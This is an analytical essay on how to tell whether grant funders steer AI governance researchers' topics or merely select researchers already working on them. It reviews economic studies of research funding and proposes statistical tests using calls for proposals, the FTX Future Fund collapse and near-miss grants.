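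A funder can also put people off a topic before they apply. A critic argued that Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some right-of-centre policy groups gave founders a strong incentive not to work with the political right. Muehlhauser replied that the real shortage was of promising groups. Both could be true. Founders who expected a refusal may never have started such groups, and Muehlhauser's main donor would then have helped cause the shortage he saw.

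## How have other fields separated funder influence from researcher interest?

Economists have studied this problem in medical research, where they can see which scientists applied for funding as well as which received it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topic.

### Myers's estimate

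Scientists can ask the NIH for money in two ways. In its open competitions, they can propose almost anything related to health. In a targeted call, the NIH sets money aside for a topic it has chosen, such as new technologies for studying the microbes in the human body. A scientist who works on something else has to decide whether the chance of this money is worth the trouble of moving. Myers used many such decisions to work out how much trouble scientists think it is:

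1. He scored how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to the text of each call, using a program built to find related articles in the PubMed database. The score is higher when both texts use the same rare terms many times.
2. He estimated how a scientist's probability of applying depends on this similarity and on the amount of money in the call.
3. He used the result to predict every scientist's probability of applying to every call. Adding up everyone else's probabilities gives the number of rivals a scientist should expect. If 1,000 others each have a 1 per cent chance of applying, she should expect 10.
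4. He repeated the second step with the expected number of rivals included. Large sums attract rivals, and rivals put people off, so leaving them out makes scientists look less interested in money than they are.
5. He compared the effect of similarity with the effect of money.

The data cover 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call, of which 5.5 in 10,000 led to an application. The table shows how many more applications Myers found per 10,000 pairs when money or similarity was one standard deviation higher.

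| | More money | More similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring rivals | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| Allowing for rivals | 4.1 | 17.5 |

After accounting for rivals, similarity matters about 4.3 times as much as money. Three of the other similarity measures Myers tried give ratios between 3.2 and 5.6.

According to an early abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation takes a four-fold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

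One standard deviation is a fairly small change in topic. Myers gives the example of a team that has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very similar next project. Testing a DNA vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV, also in monkeys, would be one standard deviation further away. Myers estimates that the team would need about four times the expected funding to be as willing to do that project as the dengue one.

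Myers (2024) puts the elasticity at about 0.1 in his lecture slides, *The Economics of Science*, which means that 10 per cent more money makes up for a loss of only about 1 per cent in similarity. When Myers compared NIH awards to the same scientist, those from targeted calls were about 22 per cent larger in their first year than those from open competitions. At an elasticity of 0.1, that premium would make up for a loss of only about 2 per cent in similarity.

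A targeted call mostly attracts people who already work close to its topic, which is a selection effect. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to a call has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Funders also steer scientists' choice of topics to some extent. Scientists' applications to targeted calls resemble their earlier work less than their applications to open competitions do, and Myers reports that winning a targeted grant causes a significant and lasting change in what they study.

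The estimate depends on how the NIH chooses its topics. NIH staff told Myers that they mostly use targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. This suggests that bigger sums may go to topics scientists dislike, in which case the estimate would understate money's influence and overstate the cost of getting scientists to switch topics. The bias would run the other way if the NIH offered the most money for topics that scientists were about to take up anyway.

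But Congress also asks the NIH for research on particular diseases, partly because of lobbying, and lobbying tends to be stronger where the scientific opportunities are better. Myers found that the calls didn't appear to target fashionable topics, but the amounts could still be related to scientists' interests.

Myers's weakest assumption is probably that the closeness of one scientist's work to a funding call affects other scientists only by making her more likely to compete with them. This would be wrong if people who work on the topic discuss with each other whether to apply. Myers heard nothing to suggest that such discussions mattered at the NIH, which has roughly 140,000 potential applicants.

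### Joining funding records to texts

Myers's method requires journal articles and funding calls with written aims. Think tank research often involves neither, so the closest precedent for studying it comes from research on climate scepticism.

Justin Farrell, a sociologist at Yale, studied the role of corporate money in 164 organisations that had expressed scepticism about climate change. He collected all 40,785 texts they produced on the subject between 1993 and 2013, including policy statements, press releases, blog posts, conference transcripts and published papers, and analysed them by computer. He also mapped 4,556 people with ties to the organisations.

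In a companion paper, Farrell (2016) used news articles, 1,930 presidential documents and 7,786 documents from the floor of Congress for comparison. A similar comparison would be useful in AI governance. If export controls came up more often in newspapers, Congress and think-tank reports at the same time, public events might explain much of the rise.

Farrell's data can show whether organisations with corporate money wrote about different topics from those without it, but not whether the money caused the difference. A company that wants to cast doubt on climate models can pay an organisation to start writing about them (steering) or fund one that already does (selection). Attributing the difference to the money requires assuming that the two groups would otherwise have written about the same topics, which is hard to believe when donors chose which organisations to fund.

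The texts are dated and span twenty years, so researchers could compare what an organisation wrote before and after its first corporate donation. This comparison still wouldn't settle the matter if organisations changed topic in the hope of a donation, or if donors were responding to a change already under way.

*Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* describes the earlier evidence cautiously, as a correlation between corporate funding and particular topics. The researchers tried to link specific claims by conservative think tanks to their funding, including money from Donors Trust and Donors Capital Fund, which conceal the original donor. They used existing funding data for 2003 to 2010 and focused on the ten donors with the most connections to recipients. After they merged this with their own data on texts, gaps in the funding records left only 14 observations.

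With 14 observations, a correlation has to be above about 0.53 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A sample this small would probably miss a moderate effect of funding on topics, or a donor who strongly influenced two or three organisations but had no effect on the rest.

### Asking researchers where their ideas come from

Texts show what people wrote but not why. *Research grants, sources of ideas and the effects on academic research* (Hottenrott and Lawson, 2014) surveyed science and engineering units at German universities about the sources of their research ideas and compared the answers with the units' funding sources.

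Research units with industry funding were more likely to get ideas from the private sector. The larger industry's share of a unit's budget, the more likely large firms were to influence its research agenda. Units with public grants put more weight on conferences and scientific sources.

Asking researchers where the idea for a project came from is better than asking whether a grant changed their minds. A professor may believe that she chose her own topic and still remember that she got the idea from an engineer at a car company.

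The direction of cause is again unclear. A department that has worked with car companies for decades will probably get both ideas and money from them, and the ideas may have come first. Hottenrott and Lawson seem to have become more careful about this. They wrote in their 2012 draft that grants "impact research content", but in the 2014 abstract they refer only to a "relationship" between the two.

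Hottenrott and Lawson also followed the units' output for seven years after the survey. Their 2012 summary reports that departments that got ideas from large firms published less and received fewer citations per paper. Departments that got ideas from small and medium-sized firms published no less, and their professors had more patents. So "industry funding" may be too broad a category to have one effect, and the same could be true of "philanthropic funding" if it covers both a foundation with a detailed agenda and one with a vague interest in AI.

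### Winners, losers and people who never applied

Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, come closest to measuring steering directly. They studied 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, an independent non-profit, ran between 2011 and 2018. The foundation gave them every application, successful or not. There were 1,234 applications from 931 people, and 152 of them won.

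Mancuso and Broström also needed people who could have applied but didn't. They found Swedish scientists who were publishing in the same subjects and matched them to the applicants by seniority, publication record, gender and other characteristics. They also matched on how similar each person's papers had been to the call in each of the five years before it.

To measure that similarity, they used a program that represents each paper's title and abstract as a mixture of 200 topics and does the same for the call. They then compared how far each group moved towards the call in the following five years:

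*effect of applying = change among applicants − change among matched non-applicants*

Because this method compares changes, it doesn't matter if applicants were always somewhat closer to the topic. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a new technology that everyone wants to study, also cancels out.

| Comparison | Extra movement towards the call (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All applicants and non-applicants | 0.123 |
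| Losing applicants and non-applicants | 0.116 |
| Winners and losing applicants | −0.016 (not significant) |

People who applied moved towards the topic of the call, but winning made no detectable difference. The researchers had expected winners to move further, because winners had the money and had promised to do the work. Winners didn't publish significantly more than losers, so extra papers on unrelated topics can't explain why their average similarity to the call didn't rise further. There was weak evidence that younger winners, especially men, moved away from the call relative to losers.

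Mancuso and Broström think that writing an application gives researchers new ideas and contacts, which they keep using even if the foundation rejects them. They expect that many rejected applicants find other funding for the work. If they are right, a funder can influence the research of applicants it rejects.

That would also complicate the most obvious test of funder influence, which is to compare winning applicants with losing ones. If a call shifts every applicant's research equally far towards its topic, the comparison will show no difference, and researchers may conclude that the funder had no influence when it influenced both groups. A list of Coefficient Giving's rejected applicants would therefore be less informative than it sounds, unless it came with a group of similar people who never applied.

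The 0.12 can't be treated as pure steering, though. A scientist who has recently started a project on the topic has a good reason to apply, and her papers on it will come out after the call whether or not she wins. Matching on earlier papers can't account for this unpublished work. Mancuso and Broström accept that this may explain part of the result, but expect it to matter less for targeted calls than for open ones.

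They also found a slightly larger shift among applicants who passed the foundation's first screening, who had presumably put more effort into their proposals. But the screening also removes off-topic proposals, so these applicants may have already been more committed to the subject.

The Swedish result seems to conflict with Myers's finding that winners change direction. Mancuso and Broström suggest that the difference could come from the field, the funder or how similarity was measured. They also say the shift in Myers's data fades after five years, whereas Myers answers whether redirections persist with a plain "yes".

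### Money that arrives by accident

The clearest evidence comes from cases where something unrelated to the research determines who gets the money. Myers describes a 2019 study in which Azoulay, Li, Graff Zivin and Sampat found such a case in the NIH's rules.

Panels of scientists, each covering one area of science, score NIH applications. The NIH's institutes, which mostly cover diseases, then fund applications by their rank within the panel rather than their raw score. If a genetics panel gives its best application 85 points and a cell biology panel gives its fifth-best 90, a cancer institute may fund the genetics project and reject the higher-scoring one. Research on the genetics of cancer then gets extra money for reasons unrelated to its promise.

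Azoulay and colleagues used only these windfalls to estimate the effect of funding, and found that an extra $10 million led to 2.3 more patents by companies. Their main assumption is that, after controlling for the scores, luck in the rankings is unrelated to how promising an area is.

The study counted patents, but one could count papers on a topic in the same way. About half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the NIH had meant to fund, so a study limited to the intended topic would have missed them.

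Myers and Lanahan (2022) used another accidental difference in funding. The US Department of Energy gives research grants to small businesses, and some states add a bonus of 25 to 100 per cent to any grant a local firm wins. Two firms with similar projects can therefore receive different amounts because they are in different states. The comparison works if firms in the generous states are no more productive than firms elsewhere.

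Researchers can also randomize grant terms themselves. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) offered academics in a nationally representative US survey a hypothetical grant of random size and length, and asked how it would affect their research strategy. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on other researchers. Longer and larger grants both made respondents less concerned with speed.

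According to the Innovation Growth Lab's entry on the study, Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects what researchers do once they have the money. That fits Myers's earlier work. But the survey covered strategy rather than topic, and people may act differently with real money than they say they would in a hypothetical.

A much larger shock is now under way. Scientific American's *U.S. science is in chaos* reports that the NIH used to issue as many as 850 requests a year for research on specific topics. It issued 120 in 2025 and only 14 by mid-March 2026. If these requests had been keeping scientists on topics they wouldn't otherwise have chosen, some should now move back towards their earlier interests.

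It won't be a clean test, because the US government has also frozen or cancelled thousands of grants, and the NIH is awarding only about three quarters of its usual number. Scientists may leave a topic because they lack money for any research. Comparing topics that lost their funding calls with topics that never had any would help, if the general cuts affected both equally.

### What carries over to AI governance

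Changing topics is probably easier in AI governance than it was for the researchers in Myers's data. A single piece of a virologist's laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000 and is hard to use for studying anything else. A policy researcher who moves from liability law to export controls mainly has to read a lot and meet new people. Existing knowledge and preferences still make switching harder, but there is no reason to expect that it would take four times the money. Newcomers, who make up much of the field, have even less to give up. Steering could therefore be a larger part of a funder's influence in AI governance than in medicine.

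The field's small size is a serious obstacle. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 1,090 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the Swedish one. Green-Lowe counted roughly 200 full-time AI governance researchers in the United States. If half of them had funding from Open Philanthropy, the smallest effect the comparison could reliably detect would be about 0.4 standard deviations, more than three times the Swedish figure. Following each person over time would make smaller effects detectable, but a study that found nothing would still be weak evidence that the funder had no effect.

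With 140,000 potential applicants, Myers could also assume that no single scientist's decision affected the rest. That assumption isn't reasonable for compute governance, where the few dozen people in the field attend the same workshops and may discuss a call before deciding whether to apply.

A rejected NIH applicant can try the open competitions, and the rejected applicants in Mancuso and Broström's study probably had other sources of funding too. AI governance funding is more concentrated, so someone whom Coefficient Giving turns down has fewer alternatives and may leave the field. Those who stayed would then be an unusual group, perhaps people with university posts or with topics that other funders like. Comparing their papers with those of funded applicants would leave out the people the funder had affected most.

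Myers warns that his results apply to targeted calls on the scale the NIH used. One call among many at a large agency changes a scientist's prospects only slightly, but a funder that supplies most of a field's money can change which careers seem sensible. None of these studies measured an effect like that.

The Swedish method is hard to apply to general support because it needs a text that describes what the funder wanted. Open Philanthropy's request for proposals on AI governance is such a text, and it could be used to measure a shift in research from present harms towards catastrophe. But its six areas were so broad that it would be of little use for measuring shifts between governance topics.

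Farrell's method of collecting texts carries over best to AI governance research because it doesn't depend on journals. The later climate study, which was left with 14 observations, suggests that linking the texts to funding would be the larger problem.

Shared aims are harder to separate from funder influence. A medical researcher who applies to an NIH call on the microbiome need only agree with the NIH that the topic is worth studying. But many AI governance researchers share Open Philanthropy's worries about AI, and matching people by their earlier papers would miss this. Two law graduates with identical publication records may differ widely in how much they worry about AI, and the one who worries more is more likely both to apply to Open Philanthropy and to write about catastrophe later.

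When funders and researchers share aims, it is also unclear how a call for proposals influences researchers. Mancuso and Broström ask whether scientists read calls as information about which research matters most or which is likely to get funded. A researcher who trusts Open Philanthropy's judgement might take up a topic because the call persuaded her that it was important, and would do so even if she didn't need the money. This is still funder influence, but payment records would not reveal it.

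## Which tests could be run on AI governance?

At least five tests could help distinguish steering from selection in AI governance. Four of them could start from public data, but nobody appears to have published any of the five for either governance or technical AI safety.

| Test | What to compare | Result that favours steering | Result that favours selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Grants and papers on one topic, year by year | Grants rise first | Papers rise first |
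| Request for proposals | Topics the funder named and similar topics it didn't | Named topics grow faster after the call, partly through people new to them | Winners already worked on the named topics, which grow no faster than before |
| FTX collapse | Grantees who lost their money and similar people who didn't | Those who lost it return to earlier topics | They keep the same topics |
| Near misses | Applicants just above and just below the cut-off | Narrow winners move closer to the funder's topics | Both groups carry on as before |
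| New funders | Topics that only the new funders favour and other topics | Established researchers move to the new funders' topics | The money goes to people already working on them |

Each test also needs a count of the people who join and leave the field. Without it, a composition effect could pass for selection.

### Do grants or papers come first?

For the timing test, a researcher counts the grants and papers on a topic, such as compute governance, in each year. She then checks whether the number of grants in a given year tracks the number of papers in later years more closely than the number in earlier years.

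Publication delays are the main threat to a test based on timing. Suppose a think tank starts planning a report on liability in 2022, receives a grant for it in January 2024 and publishes it in mid-2025. The grant would seem to have prompted the report, although the think tank chose the topic first. The test could also miss real influence. A researcher who expects a call for proposals on export controls might write a short paper on them to improve her chances, and the paper would then appear before the money that prompted it.

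Using preprints, workshop programmes and the project lists of training fellowships would shorten the delay. But Open Philanthropy entered the field in 2015, so yearly data from then to 2025 gives only 11 points per topic, and ChatGPT's release affects the last few. The test is best at ruling out strong claims. If papers on a topic had been increasing for years before the funder's first grant for it, the funder didn't create the topic, though it may still have helped it grow.

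### Calls for proposals

A call for proposals has a date and a list of topics, so a researcher can compare changes, as Mancuso and Broström did. The usual form of this comparison is called difference-in-differences:

*papers(i, t) = a(i) + b(t) + D × named(i) × after(t) + error(i, t)*

Here *papers(i, t)* is the number of papers on topic *i* in quarter *t*. The term *a(i)* is the topic's usual level, and *b(t)* is anything that raises or lowers every topic equally in that quarter. *Named(i)* is 1 if the call includes the topic and 0 otherwise. *After(t)* is 1 once the call is out and 0 before. *D* is the effect of the call, and the error is whatever the other terms don't explain.

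Suppose papers on a named topic rise from 20 to 50 a quarter, while papers on a comparison topic rise from 40 to 55. Then *D* is (50 − 20) − (55 − 40), or 15 papers.

This calculation assumes that both topics would have gained the same number of papers without the call. In a fast-growing field, it may be more realistic to assume that both would have grown by the same percentage. The named topic would then have reached 27.5 papers, so the effect would be 22.5. Before looking at the results, researchers should choose the assumption that better fits the years before the call.

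The comparison topic can also lose researchers to the named one. Suppose five of the 50 papers came from researchers who would otherwise have written about the comparison topic. Without the call, that topic would have gained 20 papers instead of 15, and the true effect on the named topic would be 10 papers instead of 15. The best comparison topics follow the same trends as the named topic but are different enough that few researchers move between them.

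An event study estimates *D* separately for each quarter. If the estimates are rising before the call, the funder may have picked a topic that was about to grow anyway, which is the main threat to this design.

Open Philanthropy's call for benchmarks of AI agents is a good candidate for a test. Open Philanthropy held a webinar about the call in November 2023 and closed it in July 2024, after making $25 million in grants. It also listed work it would not fund under the call, including tests of models that only produce text, tests of ethics or fairness, and tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests. These would make useful comparison topics. Some grant entries mention the call by name, such as the $863,143 award in Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark*, so researchers could look up what the winners had published before.

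Alongside this call, Open Philanthropy ran a smaller one for other research on the likely effects of language models, which closed after $2 million in grants. Comparing the two calls may not show the effect of offering more money, because the smaller total may partly reflect a shortage of good applications. In that case, the amount granted would itself depend on researchers' interests.

The benchmark grants ran for six months to two years, so many of the resulting papers would have appeared in 2025 or later. By then, Open Philanthropy had opened another call on much the same subject. *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant, with a deadline of 1 April 2025. Any growth after that could come from either call.

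In its 2025 call for technical safety research, Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, starred eight that it was especially eager to fund, and marked three for which it would set a high bar. It advised applicants choosing between areas to avoid those three. If the call steered people, the starred areas should have grown fastest and the three discouraged ones slowest. The call also invited applications from people who had "barely thought about" the topics, so counting the newcomers in each area would also help show whether it steered people.

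Open Philanthropy said its list was not an objective ranking and leaned towards areas its evaluators knew. This helps a test a little, because familiarity is less likely than scientific promise to predict which areas will grow. But the evaluators may have known those areas because they were already popular. Coefficient Giving also changed its approval process for this call so its staff could move faster, and the effect of quicker decisions would be hard to separate from the effect of naming topics.

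The most useful funding call for testing influence on governance research may be Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, run jointly with Macroscopic. It offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Applications closed on 23 October 2026, and Astralis expected to make final decisions within eight weeks. Few of the resulting papers can have appeared yet, so a researcher could still publish a plan that fixes the search terms and comparison topics before seeing any results.

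Research on US–China agreements would be a poor comparison, because the call also covers ways to help the great powers coordinate. Liability law might work better. The researcher would need to read the papers as well as count keywords, in case authors had only added a mention of middle powers. She would also need good data on earlier trends. Astralis's advisers include Leicht and other researchers, so researchers' interest may have led to the call.

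Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for founders to launch AI safety initiatives, would take longer to study. New organisations have to hire people before they publish much, and the effect on research topics would come mostly from who joins the field rather than from researchers changing topics.

### The loss of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched in February 2022 and planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June, it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, of which 76, worth $20 million, were for AI (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Fortune (2022) reported a total of $160 million by 1 September.

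FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) reports that the fund's staff announced their resignation the same day and warned that the fund was unlikely to honour its commitments. Reuters counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and a total of more than $13 million for university-linked projects.

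The FTX collapse is valuable for research because the Future Fund's money disappeared due to fraud at the exchange, which had nothing to do with what its grantees were studying. A simple study would track grantees' topics before 2022, during their grants and after the collapse, and compare them with the topics of similar people who had other funders. *FTX grants*, a machine-readable list, gives the recipient, amount and purpose of each grant, but its dates need care. For example, it dates a $1 million grant for work on immigration and AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists to 27 July 2022, although the Future Fund had already described that grant in its June update.

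It would be better to compare grantees the fund had paid with grantees still waiting for their money. Both groups had passed the same selection, and the order of payment probably depended more on paperwork than on topic. Korbinian Kettnaker, for example, had won $158,000 for a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, but the money hadn't arrived by November. He couldn't find another funder and left in February 2023. A study that followed only people who kept publishing would leave him out.

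The public lists don't show which grantees were paid, so a researcher would have to ask the grantees or obtain the bankruptcy records. Some grantees were paid but later lost the money. Reuters spoke to one who was trying to return more than $150,000, and *FTX examiner report* puts recoveries from more than 50 non-profits at about $70 million.

Other funders' reactions are a larger problem. Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* announced a pause on most new commitments in AI risk and related areas, and a higher bar for future grants. People who had never taken FTX money therefore faced delays and cuts, which would make the collapse look less important than it was. Open Philanthropy also invited applications from affected grantees in its own focus areas. If it funded those who worked on its preferred topics, the topics that survived would partly reflect its choices.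 Outsiders can't identify every affected grantee it funded, because Open Philanthropy published its support for individuals' career transitions as a single total of $753,162.

ChatGPT came out 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy, so a change of topic in 2023 could be a response to either event. The FTX Future Fund was also less than nine months old when the company went bankrupt, so grantees who kept their topics after losing its money might have chosen them long before it existed. Their persistence would be weak evidence about the influence of a funder that had supported the field for a decade.

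The fund's own experience is some evidence for selection. It hoped that large sums, an open call, easy forms and wide publicity would attract founders from outside its usual circles. It attracted fewer newcomers than it expected, at least within the three-week application period, and most of the applications that interested it came from effective altruists or people already working in its areas.

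The fund's regranting programme, which let more than 100 outsiders recommend grants from their own budgets, found more new people. One was Braden Leach, a law student who had written a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention. A regrantor read it and offered to fund him, and the fund approved the grant within 24 hours. By the fund's account, the grant is why he went into biosecurity policy instead of taking a job at a law firm. It didn't change his interests, so comparing his topics before and after the grant would miss this composition effect.

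### Narrow winners and narrow losers

If a funder scores applications and funds those above a cut-off, the applicants just above and just below it should be very similar. A difference in what they study afterwards is good evidence that the grant affected their choice of topics. The test would require every application near the cut-off, its score, and each applicant's publications for several years before and after the funding decision.

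The Future Fund's open call shows what such data might look like. It received more than 1,700 applications and funded 69. First reviewers gave 20 per cent of applications at least 6 out of 10, and 18 per cent of those were funded. Another 23 per cent scored at least 4 but less than 6, and the published percentages imply that only about 1 per cent of those were funded. These figures don't prove that the funding rate jumped sharply at 6, since most of the funded applications may have scored 8 or 9. Only 15 of the 69 grants were for AI, so even the full scores would give a very small sample of AI grants.

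Open Philanthropy may have similar data from after the FTX collapse. It set its new funding bar by ranking grants, dividing them into tiers and calculating how much it would spend if it funded everything above each tier. If the ranking included existing grantees, researchers could compare the grantees just above the new bar with those just below it.

If a near-miss study found no difference between winners and losers, the result would be hard to interpret. Mancuso and Broström found that winners and losers of Swedish grants moved towards the funder's topic by similar amounts, so the study also needs people who never applied. Open Philanthropy said in its governance call that it might pass promising proposals to other funders, so some of its narrow losers could end up funded by someone else. If unsuccessful applicants leave the field, the researcher should record that as a result rather than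 drop them from the sample.

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026), who also helped draft the middle-powers call, describes headhunting founders as part of a grantmaker's job. Grants made this way have no rejected applicants, so a near-miss study would leave them out, even though funders may have more influence when they recruit the grantee.

### New funders

By Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety money will fall from 72 per cent in 2025 to 54 per cent in 2026. If its preferences have kept research topics from changing, those topics should start to shift towards what the new funders prefer.

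To test this, a researcher would list the topics each new funder names in its calls and grants, and remove those that Coefficient Giving also favours. She would then count how many people who had published before 2026 later moved to the remaining topics. Papers from 2026 grants will mostly appear in 2027 or later, so now is a good time to record the starting point.

If one of those topics grew, some of the extra researchers might be people whose applications to study it Coefficient Giving had rejected. The new funder would have selected these researchers rather than steered them, but their earlier rejections would suggest that Coefficient Giving had been keeping the topic small. Checking this would require the rejected applications, which the public data doesn't include.

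The main threat to this test is that the old and new funders may not be independent. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that the OpenAI Foundation hired one of Berger's colleagues to lead its work on AI and disease. Berger also said that the two organisations compare notes and work on many of the same issues. If they want the same research, a fall in Coefficient Giving's share won't change the mix of topics, whether or not funding influences what researchers study.

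Advances in AI could also lead to both new funding and new research interests. The Next Web cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. Most of it would probably go to causes other than AI governance. The sum depends on what AI companies are worth, and the advances that raise their value also give governance researchers new things to study.

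The fall in Meta's share price in 2022 is a cleaner source of variation in funding. Open Philanthropy gave it as a separate reason for raising its bar for grants that year, and it presumably had little to do with AI governance. But FTX collapsed the same year, so it would be difficult to tell the effects of the two events apart.

### How large an effect could a small field reveal?

Suppose a study covers 100 funded and 100 unfunded researchers, and about 20 per cent of all of them work on some topic. Even if funding made no difference, the two groups' shares would differ a little by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

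*standard error = √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points*

0.2 × 0.8 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome that is yes in 20 per cent of cases. Dividing it by 100 gives the variance of one group's share, and the 2 accounts for the variation in both groups.

By the usual 5 per cent standard, a gap is significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 points. But if the true gap were exactly 11 points, the estimate would fall short of that threshold half the time. To get a significant result 80 per cent of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because an estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value only 20 per cent of the time:

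*smallest detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × 5.7 = 16 percentage points*

The study would probably detect a gap between topic shares of 28 per cent among funded researchers and 12 per cent among the others. It would miss a gap between 25 and 15 per cent more often than not. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 1,000 people in each group, roughly ten times as many as Green-Lowe's count of American researchers would allow.

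Observing the same people repeatedly helps, because most of the variation comes from lasting differences between them. Someone who has always written about liability will probably write about it next year. Comparing her with her earlier self removes that difference, and what remains is the gap between the two groups' *changes*. Let *r* be the correlation between one person's topic in two different years, and let *m* be the number of years of data before the grant, with the same number after it:

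*smallest detectable gap = 16 × √(2 × (1 − r) ÷ m)*

| Correlation between years (*r*) | One year before and one after | Three years before and three after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 points | 9 points |
| 0.8 | 10 points | 6 points |
| 0.9 | 7 points | 4 points |

With a correlation of 0.5 and one year on each side, the extra data doesn't help, because subtracting the earlier year adds as much noise as it removes. The last column is somewhat optimistic because the formula assumes that *r* is the same however far apart the years are, but a researcher who spends two years on one report has in effect chosen her topic only once.

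Correlation between colleagues' topics is a more serious problem. If a think tank's director sets its agenda, ten researchers there may make only one or two independent choices of topic between them. Suppose each group of 100 consists of ten teams of ten, and colleagues' topics have a correlation of 0.3. This multiplies the variance by 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, and raises the smallest gap detectable in a single year from 16 to 30 points.

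The FTX study would have even less data. The Future Fund had made 76 AI grants by June 2022, many of them for technical work. With 20 governance grantees and a comparison group of 100 people, the smallest detectable gap in a single year would be 27 points. With one year of data before and one after, and a correlation of 0.8, it would be 17 points. The study might detect a mass return to earlier topics, but it would probably miss a smaller shift.

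### What funders could release

Funders already hold much of the missing data. The most useful items would be:

- the first statement of interest from every applicant, with its date, or at least its topic
- reviewers' scores, the cut-off and the decision at each stage
- the dates of payments, and which grants the funder renewed, reduced or ended
- whether the applicant or the grantmaker first proposed the project
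- which rejected proposals the funder passed on to others.

The statements of interest may be the easiest to use. Open Philanthropy's technical safety call asked for only 300 words, so each statement is a short record of what an applicant wanted to study before the funder commented on it. But applicants had already read the call, so researchers would also need to look at their earlier publications to see whether it had changed their plans.

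There are good reasons not to put all this online. Applicants didn't expect outsiders to read their proposals, a rejection could embarrass them in front of employers or other funders, and a rival could copy an unfunded idea. Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for leaving some grants off its public list, such as concern about a grantee's safety or political opponents, also apply to rejected applicants.

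Removing names wouldn't protect applicants very well. Only a few dozen people work on some governance topics, so a topic, a country and a month could be enough to identify someone. Publishing only totals is safer but less informative. For example, if the 33 winners of grantmaking.ai's 2026 round were spread over eight topics, there would be about four per topic, and a rule that hid totals below five would remove many of them.

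Confidential access, such as Mancuso and Broström had in Sweden, is a better compromise. A funder of AI governance could share its files with an outside team, or run the team's code on its own computers and return only the results. A funder that expected an unflattering answer might refuse, or choose a friendly team. The results would be more convincing if the team published its methods first and the funder agreed in advance to let the team report whatever it found.

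In future calls, funders could use the application form to ask applicants for consent to this kind of research. Applicants who refused might differ from those who agreed, but the funder could at least report the number in each group and how often each group won funding.

Funders could also use a lottery to choose among applicants whom their reviewers rate equally. The Future Fund set a partial precedent by using some randomisation to decide who received a regranting budget and who could only recommend grants. With 20 winners and 20 losers, a single year of data could reveal only a gap of about 35 points or more between the groups. Five similar rounds would bring each group to 100 people and lower the smallest detectable gap to 16 points.
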